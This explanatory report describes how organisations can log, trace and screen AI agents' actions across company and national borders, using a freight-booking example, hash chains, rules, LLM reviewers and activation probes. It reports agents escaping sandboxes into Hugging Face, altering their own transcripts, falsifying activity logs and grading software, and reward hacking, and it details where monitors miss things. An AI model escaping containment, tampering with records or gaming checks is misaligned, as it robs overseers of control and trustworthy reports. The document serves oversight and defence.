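# Monitoring AI agents' actions across organisations and borders: logs, pattern-based screening, error rates and oversight

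## What is a cross-boundary action, and who can see it?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, fill in forms and, more recently, buy things. Some of these actions take effect in another organisation's computer systems, often in another country. Monitoring them means keeping records, comparing the records with rules or with normal behaviour, and responding when something looks wrong. This is hard because the records are split between several organisations, and each holds only a part.

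### How an agent acts

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output, mostly text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that output into something a computer can execute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out and the result goes back to the model. Each request to a program or service, such as running a command, reading a file or making a payment, is a tool call. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that the harness also holds the passwords and determines which tools the model can reach. The model's text therefore shows only what the agent requested, and finding out what it did requires the harness's records.

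Suppose a pump manufacturer in Germany runs an agent built on an American developer's model. An employee tells the agent to ship twelve crates of pumps to a customer in Jakarta before the end of the month, for no more than 9,000 euros. The harness runs on servers that the manufacturer rents from a cloud provider. It sends the instruction and a list of available tools to the developer's computers, and receives a request to get prices from a freight broker in Singapore. The broker's system returns three quotes. The harness passes them to the model, which responds with a request to book the second-cheapest, at 7,800 euros. One more tool call pays the broker from the company's bank account, and the employee reads a two-line message with a booking number.

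Nothing has gone wrong with this booking. The manufacturer is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. The broker is the receiving organisation, whose system the agent acts on. The booking is a cross-boundary action because it takes effect in a system run by a different organisation from the operator and under a different country's law. Either difference would have been enough.

### Three edges

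Before an agent does real work, developers usually test it in a closed-off environment, or sandbox, where it might make a simulated booking with a simulated broker. Agents can escape these environments. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face, as Fischer and Presta recount in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). An agent that escapes only into its own operator's live systems has not taken a cross-boundary action, and the operator can deal with the problem alone. If the agent reaches another organisation's server, that organisation has a problem too and may not know that a test was under way.

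The edge of an organisation matters for a different reason. One management can read all the logs, withdraw any password and reverse many mistakes inside it, but not beyond it. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where several organisations accept a common framework, such as a marketplace's terms, from the open internet, where agents may meet with no shared rules. The freight booking could fall into either setting, depending on whether the broker sells through a marketplace or a website open to anyone. In both, each company's logs and monitoring stop at its own edge by default. The operator also loses the power to undo what its agent has done. Once the broker has reserved space on a ship, the manufacturer can ask for a cancellation, invoke the contract or go to court, all of which take far longer than the booking did.

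National and organisational boundaries do not always coincide. If the manufacturer had booked through its own subsidiary in Singapore, the action would have crossed a national border but stayed within one corporate group. If the broker had been in Hamburg, the action would have crossed between companies in the same country. The governing law can depend on where the operator has its seat, where the servers are, where the goods go and whom the action affects, so more than one country may have a good claim to apply its law.

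There is little evidence on how much agent activity has outside effects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half concerned software engineering, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and because agents make so many, even a small share is a large number of actions. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that firms mostly confined their outward-facing agents to narrow jobs such as answering customer queries. An agent that chooses and pays a broker is therefore somewhat ahead of common practice.

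### Who sees what

Five organisations handle part of the freight booking. The table sets out what each can normally record, assuming that it keeps records at all.

| Party | What it can record | What its own records do not show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (German manufacturer) | The instruction, the model's outputs, every tool call and reply, the permissions it gave the agent | What the broker does after accepting the booking; what happens inside the developer's systems |
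| Developer (American AI company) | The text that reaches the model and the text that goes back, including requested tool calls | Whether the booking really took place; which requests belong to one task; whether a person approved the step afterwards |
| Cloud provider | Which customer rented which machines, for how long, and how much computing they used | What the work was for, and usually whether an agent did it |
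| Broker (Singapore) | The quote request, the booking, the customer account, the time and network address | The employee's instruction and spending limit; often, whether the customer was a person or an agent |
| Bank | Payer, payee, amount, time and payment reference | The quotes and the cargo; who or what decided to pay, unless the payment carries a marker |

The operator, who runs the agent, has the widest view. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, observe that the operator can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the part that concerns its own service. An operator may still choose not to store this information, to protect privacy. Even a full record of tool calls may not show on whose behalf the agent made them. In an ordinary business application, a logged change can be traced to a session and then to the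 user who logged in. With agents the chain is longer and can pass through other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. If that sample is representative, most operators could not make full use of their wider view.

The developer has a limited view of what the agent does, even though its model made every decision in the freight example. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, and that it cannot tell whether the financial trades its model orders are executed. A harness connected to a simulated exchange can send back the same confirmation as one connected to a real exchange. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, the company can follow a task from start to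 finish. The limit therefore arises when a developer sells access to a model as a component, and largely disappears when it also supplies the finished agent.

The broker may well not know that its customer is an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could verify where they came from. The index did not test the agents' behaviour, so some may disclose more than their documentation shows. Practice may also have changed since the index closed at the end of 2025.

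Card payments show that an industry can close such gaps when it wants to. Reid and colleagues report that in January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, a service that lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer each recognise that an agent made a purchase. An ordinary bank transfer from a manufacturer to its broker carries no such marker. The cloud provider is the least informed of the five. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could notice very large deployments of agents from the computing power they use, but one freight booking would not stand out.

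Pooling all the records is not an obvious remedy, because a broker who could read the agent's full record would learn that the manufacturer was willing to pay 9,000 euros, and would probably quote a higher price next time. Shi and DiFranzo argue that outsiders affected by an action may need only a few things: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. Somebody would still have to connect the records to provide these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the task of keeping records coherent across organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. This is workable in a marketplace, but nobody operates such a layer between a manufacturer and a broker who found each other through a website. If the two later disagree about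 whether the booking was authorised, each may produce an accurate log that does not settle the dispute.

### What a monitor might look for

The simplest thing to monitor for is a mistake, such as the agent sending the pumps to Surabaya or booking them twice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things that monitoring should detect, along with unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Spotting a wrong port requires knowing the instruction. The manufacturer knows it, but the broker doesn't and so has no reason to question Surabaya as a destination.

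An agent can exceed its permission without misunderstanding its task. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through several days of negotiation, its owner notices an error and cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. A log of the purchase alone would not show the breach. To detect it, a monitor has to compare the purchase with the permission in force at the time, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that a record of tool calls may omit the version of the policy that applied.

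Comparing an agent's actions with its instructions does not reveal misuse by the person giving the instructions. If an employee tells the agent to ship company goods to a friend's warehouse, and the agent does so within its permissions, the action matches the instruction even though the instruction is itself the offence. If the whole company is involved, it has the best view of the misuse but the least interest in looking for it, so detection falls to the developer, the broker or the bank, which have only partial records. Chan and colleagues add that a malicious user could assemble and run an agent without any commercial provider to avoid detection.

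One country may also forbid an action that another allows. Suppose that one of the countries involved requires an export licence for pumps of this type and the others do not. The tool call that books the freight is identical with or without the licence. To judge it, a monitor would need the pumps' technical specification, the identity of their final user, the licence, if there is one, and a decision about which country's export law applies. Some of that information is in the manufacturer's export department and some is in government registers, but it need not appear in the booking.

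A complete file on the cargo would also not be enough, because legal duties attach to roles as well as to acts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that negotiates retail purchases for consumers, which would fall under different rules from one that performs business functions in a large enterprise. The same shipment could put the manufacturer, but not the broker, in breach of the law. An alert on it could be correct under one country's law and mistaken under another's, even if the software made no error. Whoever designs the screening has to choose the applicable law before comparing anything, because they can't determine it from logs, however extensive.

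### Recording, screening, blocking and investigating

People often use "monitoring" for four activities that can exist without one another. Recording produces a log, which is a time-stamped record made as events happen. Screening automatically compares agents' actions with rules, known warning signs, normal behaviour or a written policy. Blocking stops an action before it takes effect. Investigation traces a result back to its cause, sometimes months later.

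Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference between recording and screening with a messaging service whose filter can delete a harmful message instantly without anyone keeping a record of the chat. Some AI providers offer business customers a similar arrangement, in which they check for abuse in real time and store little or no data. This protects trade secrets but leaves investigators with very little evidence. The opposite arrangement, a complete log that nobody reads until something goes wrong, is at least as easy to set up.

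Blocking is most useful just before a step that is hard to reverse. Shi and DiFranzo note that a request for approval comes too late to matter if it arrives after the payment. Blocking works best with clear rules, such as a spending limit, because the decision has to be immediate. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that an allowed action still needs a trace, in reply to the view that blocking matters more than any later audit. The freight booking, for example, could pass every rule on Monday and turn out on Friday to have sent the goods to the wrong port.

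Published designs for agent systems describe how activity is recorded far more often than how people can intervene or recover from errors. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described records of the agent's activity, six the point at which someone could step in, and two the means of recovering from a wrong action. They chose documents rich in technical detail and could assess only what was public, so the counts do not measure how many companies have such controls in private.

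An alert is a screening result that calls for a response from a person or an automatic safeguard. Suppose the manufacturer flags every payment to a new supplier. The first payment to the Singapore broker raises an alert, which is a false alarm because the payment was permitted and harmless. It would be a miss if the agent exceeded its spending limit and no alert followed.

Screening can miss an action in two ways. It may examine the action and find nothing, in which case a better rule might help, or the action may never reach it, for example because an employee ran a second agent from a private laptop. The share of agent activity that reaches the screening system is its coverage. A company that counts errors only among screened actions can report very few misses while most of its agents' work goes unexamined. The problem gets worse across organisations, because the manufacturer's screening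 stops where the broker's systems begin, and the broker, if it screens at all, may be looking for fraud by people rather than problems with agents.

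## What must be recorded to trace an action from one organisation to another?

Much of the current thinking on this question goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), which describes three measures: identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring that can flag or stop an action, and activity logs for reconstructing events afterwards. The paper presents these as options to study, with more intrusive versions for riskier agents, and does not call for their immediate adoption.

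Chan and colleagues suggest that the identifier for a request to a web service could be a header, a short piece of text sent with the request. It may state only that an agent is involved, or it may identify a particular agent. An identifier for a particular agent can lead to an "agent card", a file that might cover the agent's goals, permissions and tools, test results for the underlying model, and the people and companies behind the agent. If a regulator heard that an agent was running financial scams, it could match the identifier in the transactions to a card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. This works only if the agent keeps the same identifier and somebody maintains the card.

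The 2024 paper described these mechanisms but, as *Auditable Agents* points out, did not build a complete audit system. Companies have since built parts of one. According to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), Microsoft's Agent 365 gives each agent a unique identity in Entra, the company's identity service, and another Microsoft tool finds agents that have no accountable owner. Such agents may be common. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered agents running that nobody had approved, though the figure is rough and the survey was run for a vendor of control tools. The same work proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date.

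A register of this kind helps the German manufacturer keep track of its own freight agent, but it is of little use to the broker in Singapore, who normally can't search a customer's internal directory. The broker needs the relevant information to be sent with the booking or available on request afterwards.

### What a log entry should contain

Agent logs usually record operations in detail but are less consistent in recording permissions and reasoning, according to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such logs. This is a serious weakness when two organisations disagree about whether an action was allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* stresses that a valid credential doesn't settle such a dispute. The credential identifies the agent making the request, but that agent may still have no authority to make a specific booking.

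The table shows what two matching entries for the freight booking could look like. The names and numbers are fictitious.

| Field | Manufacturer's log | Broker's log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | freight-agent-07, version 2.3 | freight-agent-07, version 2.3, as stated in the request |
| Acting for | J. Brandt, logistics department | The manufacturer, customer account 5512 |
| Permission used | Token K-88, under freight policy 12: up to 9,000 euros, until 31 March | Token K-88: may book freight on account 5512 |
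| Tool | Broker's booking service | Booking service |
| Parameters | 12 crates of pumps to Jakarta, second quote, 7,800 euros | 12 crates of pumps to Jakarta, second quote, 7,800 euros |
| Result | Confirmation FR-20931 received | Space reserved, booking FR-20931 |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14:07 UTC | 3 March, 09:14:08 UTC |
| Approval | None needed up to 9,000 euros | No information |
| Task number | 4471-A | 4471-A |

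The two entries share enough information for an investigator to match them, but the spending limit appears only in the manufacturer's log.

Several of these fields are harder to fill in than they look. The version field has to cover both the model and the harness, but the operator may not know exactly which model ran. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format with separate fields for the model the operator requested and the model that answered. The format, designed mainly for software development, requires the accountable owner and the outcome. The agent's identifier, the human reviewers and the number linking several sessions are optional. This is reasonable for software because each saved change to the code has its own identifier. But if a freight booking were logged with only the mandatory fields, it could be impossible to match with the broker's log.

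The permission field should point to the exact rules in force at the time. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) have every entry refer to a "contract", a file that fixes whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which policy applies and for how long. A separate log lists revoked contracts, and the system rechecks it before each action with an outside effect. The purchasing agent in the previous section, whose owner cut its limit during a negotiation, would have failed that check if the owner had revoked the old contract and issued a new one.

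Timestamps help match entries only if both companies' clocks are roughly right. Rhodes and Kang rely on the clock of the component that writes the log and treat all other times as advisory. But two companies have two such clocks, and a difference of a few seconds between them can reverse the apparent order of a request and its answer. A blank approval field can mean that no approval was needed, that nobody gave it, or that nobody recorded it. The entry should make clear which applies and, if a person approved the action, name them.

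Some causes of an action arise long before the task begins. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document that an agent finds on the web can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. A log of the later session would look normal up to the harmful action, so to find the cause, an investigator would need a record of what the agent had stored in its memory and when. Chan and colleagues add that logs may have to be kept after the agent no longer exists, and that investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work.

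Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that a bank would face impractical costs if it logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They also want any shared log format to include privacy protections from the start. They suggest that such a format record at least the model, the tools and the data that the agent accessed. This would help an organisation monitor its own agents, but it leaves out the authority and the task number, which another organisation would need.

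More detail would not necessarily help outsiders either. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person affected by an action may be unable to access or understand a very long trace.

### How the link breaks

Suppose the broker's system discards the task number because its database has no field for it. This is harmless if all goes well, since both companies have the booking number. But if the broker's confirmation gets lost, the agent receives an error, tries again and gets a confirmation for a second booking. The manufacturer's log shows one failed attempt and one success, while the broker's log shows two valid bookings from a regular customer. With the task number, the broker could have seen that both bookings belonged to the same job and asked whether the customer wanted twenty-four crates shipped. Without it, somebody has to compare times, amounts and cargo by hand, probably after the second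 invoice arrives.

Shared credentials can also make an action hard to trace. If three of the manufacturer's employees and four of its agents all use one password for the broker's website, every booking appears in the broker's log under account 5512, and the broker can't tell a person from an agent or one agent from another. The manufacturer may be able to use its own logs to identify the person or agent, but not if the booking came from a laptop that keeps none. Withdrawing the password to stop one faulty agent also locks out the other three agents and all the employees.

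The link is most easily lost when agents pass work on. The freight agent might hand the booking to a second agent that specialises in customs forms, and the broker might use its own agent to hire a lorry in Jakarta. Each company that receives part of the job tends to give it a new number. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that no one can reconstruct such a chain from ordinary audit logs, even in principle, because each entry records only who acted at that moment. It proposes attaching a lasting identifier for the delegation to every resulting event, and recording each time one agent passes authority to another.

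Reid and colleagues recommend something similar for human readers, a short note at every hand-off that gives the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context. A supervisor could then follow the job without reading the messages between the agents. Each hand-off also needs to record the permission, since a well-designed chain never widens it. If the freight agent may spend 9,000 euros, the customs agent should have the same limit or a lower one, and an investigator can check this only if both limits are on record.

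### Traces, tokens and gateways

Several existing technologies can carry this information. The most widely discussed is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. It records each timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, as a "span", and related spans share a number. When one program calls another, it can send this number along so that the receiving program can record its own spans under it. The broker's system could do this with the manufacturer's number, but it could also ignore that number and start a new one without causing the booking to fail.

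Linking agents' actions takes deliberate work even within one system. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a group of agents that monitor computer systems and record their own activity with OpenTelemetry. Each agent writes a separate log, so following a request from one agent to the next means joining the logs. Passing the shared number in the agents' messages would make the request directly traceable. Tracing is also difficult because, according to *Traccia* (2026), the frameworks companies use to build agents produce logs in very different forms. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes an effort to agree on a common vocabulary for frameworks including CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph.

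Even with a common vocabulary, companies would still need a way to record the authority behind an action. OpenTelemetry may treat a single run of the agent as one trace, whereas the employee's permission to ship pumps lasts until the end of the month and may cover several runs. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* concludes that the standard can carry a delegation identifier but does not define one. Two companies would have to agree on the field's name and meaning.

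Delegated access tokens address authority more directly. A token is a credential, usually short-lived, that specifies what its holder may do and when the permission expires. It lets the agent book freight without the employee's password. OAuth, the most common standard for such tokens, has an extension with separate fields for the person whose authority is in use and the software using it, which would let the broker record both. This works only if the broker supports the extension, and a small company that gives each customer a single password for its booking system does not. Even where it is supported, a token that permits freight bookings does not show whether the employee wanted pumps or anything else sent to Jakarta.

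The third technology is a gateway, a checkpoint that an agent's tool calls must pass through. It can allow or refuse each call and log its decisions. Kainan and Hershman note that a proxy on this path can record calls even if the harness produces no logs of its own. A gateway handles only the traffic that comes through it, so its log would omit any calls an agent sent to the broker by another route.

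Researchers from universities, civil society and industry examined today's four most widely used frameworks and found serious gaps, according to Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), an automated French summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The frameworks had no lasting agent identifiers and no record of which people had approved which tasks. The researchers compare this to a bank whose thousand employees have access to customers' accounts, get new badges every day and leave no record of their managers' approvals. The finding is hard to check because the summary gives little detail and does not name the frameworks.

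Other work describes similar gaps in particular products. LangGraph can pause an agent until a person approves the next step, but *Right to History* (2026) finds that the pause leaves no verifiable history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares what different frameworks supply with what the operator must add. OpenAI's framework has built-in tracing and Anthropic's has a permissions system, but with both, the operator must build the record of how work passed from one agent to another. With CrewAI, the operator must also supply the agent's identity. A competent company can fill these gaps itself, but if every company fills them differently, the logs still won't match.

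Somebody therefore has to choose the task number and make sure it is preserved. If no marketplace operator does this, the manufacturer and the broker would have to arrange it in their contract, just as companies already agree to quote each other's order numbers on invoices.

### Making changes visible with a hash chain

Matching entries are of limited use in a dispute if either company could have edited its own log. A hash chain makes such editing detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, the slightest change produces a completely different one, and there is no practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint. Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, and the software includes that earlier fingerprint in the text it uses to calculate the next one.

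Suppose the freight agent had broken its limit and paid 9,400 euros. The fingerprints here are made up and have three characters, while real ones commonly have 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: ship 12 crates, limit 9,000 euros | none | 4c1 |
| 2 | Book freight for 9,400 euros | 4c1 | 9ae |
| 3 | Pay broker 9,400 euros | 9ae | 07d |

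A month later, someone at the manufacturer changes the amount in entry 2 to 8,900 euros. An auditor can discover this as follows:

1. The auditor recalculates the fingerprint of entry 1 and gets 4c1, which matches the copy in entry 2.
2. The auditor recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 from its present content and gets b35.
3. Entry 3 still contains 9ae. The mismatch shows that someone altered entry 2 after the software had written entry 3.

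A more careful forger would also change the payment in entry 3, replace 9ae with b35 and recalculate the last fingerprint. The chain would then be consistent again. To guard against this, the manufacturer can regularly send its latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or the broker. If the auditor holds 07d, it can detect a rewritten chain that ends in a different fingerprint. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has removed entries from the end, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. Rhodes and Kang add a digital signature to each entry, so that a forger would also need the recorder's secret key.

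The added time and storage appear modest. In a prototype on a single machine, Rhodes and Kang's system, which does considerably more than chain the entries, added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of larger batches. A standard record of eight events took about 1.1 kilobytes after compression.

Fingerprints can also protect a trade secret. The manufacturer could send the broker a fingerprint of its instruction with the booking, and reveal the instruction only if the two later went to court. The broker could then check that nobody had changed it since the booking. The manufacturer would need to attach a long random number to the instruction before hashing it. Otherwise, the broker could try every plausible spending limit until one produced the right fingerprint.

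None of this proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the harness had recorded 8,900 euros when the agent paid 9,400, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. Nor can a chain show that the log is complete, since an unrecorded action leaves no gap in it. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about signatures, which show who produced a record but not whether its claims are true or it includes every relevant fact.

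Rhodes and Kang treat completeness as an assumption with its own probability of failure, and try to design the system to make that failure less likely. Only one component holds the credentials that can change anything in the outside world, and it acts on calls that the gateway has approved. An agent that bypassed the gateway would not have these credentials. This protection fails if an employee pastes a password into the agent's instructions.

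Comparing the two companies' logs provides a check that neither company can build into its own log. If the broker has a booking under task 4471-A and the manufacturer has no such entry, either the manufacturer's log is incomplete or someone has used the manufacturer's token without permission. The companies could find such discrepancies by exchanging lists of task numbers and amounts once a week, without opening their full records to each other. The method fails if both companies want to hide the same transaction, but a bank or customs office may still have a record of it.

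### Who writes the log

*Who Can Say No?* reports that agents have falsified their own activity logs and altered the software that graded them, so the record should come from the system that monitors the agent, never from the agent itself. Rhodes and Kang assign planning, permission, execution and record-keeping to different components, so that a compromised model can propose a harmful action but cannot rewrite the record of it. Kainan and Hershman want session logs stored where the agent cannot reach them, and they warn that an agent may be able to influence controls inside the harness.

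The agent's own words can still be worth keeping. Its stated reasons may help explain why it chose the second-cheapest quote, and its closing message is evidence of what the employee believed had happened. An investigator should treat both as the agent's account of events and rely on records from the gateway, the broker and the bank to establish what it did.

A company can test whether its records are good enough before it needs them. Reid and colleagues recommend periodically sampling completed jobs and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence and where someone could have stepped in. For actions that cross from one organisation to another, the test would need a reviewer from each side. The manufacturer and the broker could pick an old booking, give each reviewer only their own company's log, and check whether the two accounts describe the same shipment.

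## How does screening turn logs into alerts?

Agents produce far more log entries than people can read, so companies rely on software to pick out the few that need a response. The five main methods examine different things, from a single field in a log to the numbers inside a running model, and each misses problems that another can find.

### Fixed rules and lists

The simplest method checks one log entry at a time, comparing a field such as the destination or the amount with a list or a limit, and raises an alert if the entry breaks the rule. The list can name either forbidden destinations (a deny list) or the only permitted ones (an allow list). In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI describes restricting outbound connections from its research systems to a small set of approved destinations, which is an allow list. The German manufacturer could do the same by letting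 its freight agent contact only four brokers.

Fixed rules work best for limits that people can state exactly. They are fast and always give the same result for the same entry. But a deny list can't catch an address that nobody has added to it, and a single entry often doesn't show where its contents came from. For example, if a fraudulent email gives the freight agent new bank details for the broker, the payee's name and the amount will look right, and only the account number will be wrong.

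*Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, handles this case by tracking the source of each value. A payment rule can require an account number from the company's vendor records, so a number copied from an email fails the check. The permission expires after the agent makes one payment. If no rule covers a proposed call, the system asks the user, which helps only if the user is available and attentive.

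### Rules about sequences

An agent may have a good reason to read a password and a good reason to contact an unfamiliar address. If it does one and then the other within a few minutes, it may be sending the password to a stranger. A sequence rule checks a series of log entries for events in a given order, usually within one task and a set time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) expresses such rules in a formal logic. They can refer to earlier data, for example to check where a payee's details came from, and can limit how long ago an earlier event may have happened.

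A rule for the password case could look like this in pseudocode:

```
for each entry A where A.action is "read credential":
    for each later entry B with the same task number:
        if B.action is "connect"
        and B.target is not in known_addresses
        and B.time - A.time is at most 10 minutes:
            raise alert (A, B)
```

Here are six lines from the manufacturer's log. The list of known addresses contains only the broker's.

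| Line | Time | Task | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10:02 | 4502-A | read credential | haulier's booking key |
| 2 | 09:10:05 | 4502-A | connect | haulier.example |
| 3 | 09:12:40 | 4503-A | read file | packing list |
| 4 | 09:12:44 | 4503-A | connect | broker.example |
| 5 | 09:15:20 | 4504-A | read credential | bank payment key |
| 6 | 09:15:31 | 4504-A | connect | files.example |

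Line 1 is a credential read. Line 2 belongs to the same task, comes three seconds later and has an address not on the list, so the rule raises an alert. Line 3 involves an ordinary file, so line 4 can't complete a match. Lines 5 and 6 match the same way as lines 1 and 2, so the rule raises another alert.

The alert on lines 1 and 2 is a false alarm. The manufacturer signed up with a haulier in Jakarta that morning, and the agent was logging in with the key the haulier had issued. The alert on lines 5 and 6 is correct, because the agent had no legitimate reason to contact a file-sharing site after reading the key to the company's bank account. The rule could avoid the false alarm and still catch the second case if it ignored connections to the service that issued the key. The manufacturer would need a register of which key belongs to which service, and somebody would have to update it for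 every new supplier.

Sequence rules find only the combinations someone thought to write down. They also depend on the task numbers and clocks from the previous section. If line 6 had no task number, this rule would not connect it to line 5. Elastic, a company that sells security software, considers sequences useful but easier to evade than rules about a single outcome, such as a program collecting passwords. It recommends keeping the outcome rules on even when the program is an approved agent.

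### Departures from normal behaviour

A company can describe ordinary behaviour and look for exceptions, instead of describing bad behaviour. The decision rule uses a history of what the agent, account or machine usually does, and raises an alert when something happens for the first time or falls far outside the usual range. Elastic supplies rules that detect first-time events, including one for an access key used from a new network address.

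For a quantity, the rule can be statistical. Suppose the freight agent makes ten bookings a day on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 2.5. If the manufacturer sets the threshold at three standard deviations above the average, the limit is 10 + 3 × 2.5 = 17.5, and the eighteenth booking of the day raises an alert. The manufacturer doesn't have to predict the cause, which could be the agent repeating failed bookings, a thief using its account, or unusually high sales.

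The main strength of comparing activity with a baseline is that it can reveal a problem nobody has seen before. It cannot find a prohibited action that looks like ordinary work. If the manufacturer has shipped pumps without an export licence every month for two years, another unlicensed shipment matches the baseline. Baselines are also harder to maintain for agents than for people, because a new version of the underlying model may suddenly change an agent's behaviour, and an agent that exists for only ten minutes has no history of its own.

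### A language model as reviewer

Some breaches depend on what a message means. If the freight agent tells the broker that its client could pay up to 9,000 euros, every field in the log entry may be valid, but the agent has revealed its negotiating position. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, rules about the structure of a trace cannot make such judgements. A language model can make them by comparing the trace with a written policy, such as "do not reveal spending limits". It returns a verdict, often with a severity score and an explanation. Many monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the text the agent writes while working through a task.

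Having a language model read logs costs more than applying rules. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, reports that one of its automatic checks costs practically nothing, while the language-model judge used for comparison needed five model calls per question. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces the cost by combining the two methods. Rules select the actions to review, and a language model then reads what the agent did before each selected action and decides whether that action is harmful. Another model adjusts the selection rules and the reviewing model's instructions together. This approach reduces coverage, because the reviewing model never reads an action that the rules let through.

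A reviewer also depends on the text it receives. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Both claims could be true if the monitors use a separate copy, which is a good reason to keep one.

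Even an unaltered transcript may omit important information. If a model stops writing down the plans it carries out, a reviewer has to infer them from the tool calls alone. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's Astra model, argues that newer models have become harder to monitor and that OpenAI seems to play this down.

### Classifiers on the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These represent a great deal about what the model is doing, but a person can't read them directly, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. To detect a behaviour such as cheating on a task, researchers collect activations from runs with and without it, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart.

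In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Real probes use thousands of activations, but suppose there are only three. If the activations are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.7, and the weights are 1, 2 and −1, the score is 0.2 + 3.0 + 0.7 = 3.9. If the threshold is 3, the score is above it and the probe raises an alert.

A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no compute. Using a separate language model of similar ability can double the compute, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. The same review describes systems that combine probes with a language-model classifier, which reduces both compute and errors.

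A probe may detect something that the model never writes down. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score in an unintended way. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it as it happens. It is less certain how far this extends to long tasks. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

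Probes can detect only the behaviours represented in their training examples, and they return a score without a reason. An investigator who learns that the freight agent scored 3.9 still has to find out what it was doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a possible remedy, which uses a pair of models to translate activations into readable text. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, their method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

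Only the party that runs the model can access its activations. In the freight example, that is the American developer. If the manufacturer ran a freely downloadable model on its own servers, it could use probes itself. The broker could not use them in either case.

### Joining weak signals into one alert

Many signs of trouble are too common to investigate one by one. Correlation combines several of them into a single alert if they are linked in some way, such as by involving the same machine, credential or task number, or by occurring within a short time.

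Suppose that the manufacturer and its bank both score suspicious events from 0 to 100 and investigate anything above 60. The manufacturer scores the removal of the bank payment key in the six-line log at 35, because most matches with that rule turn out to be new suppliers. An hour later, the bank sees the same key used from an unfamiliar network address and scores this at 40, because customers often change internet providers. Neither company investigates. A system that received both signals and matched them by the key could have added the scores to get 75 and raised an alert before much money had left the account.

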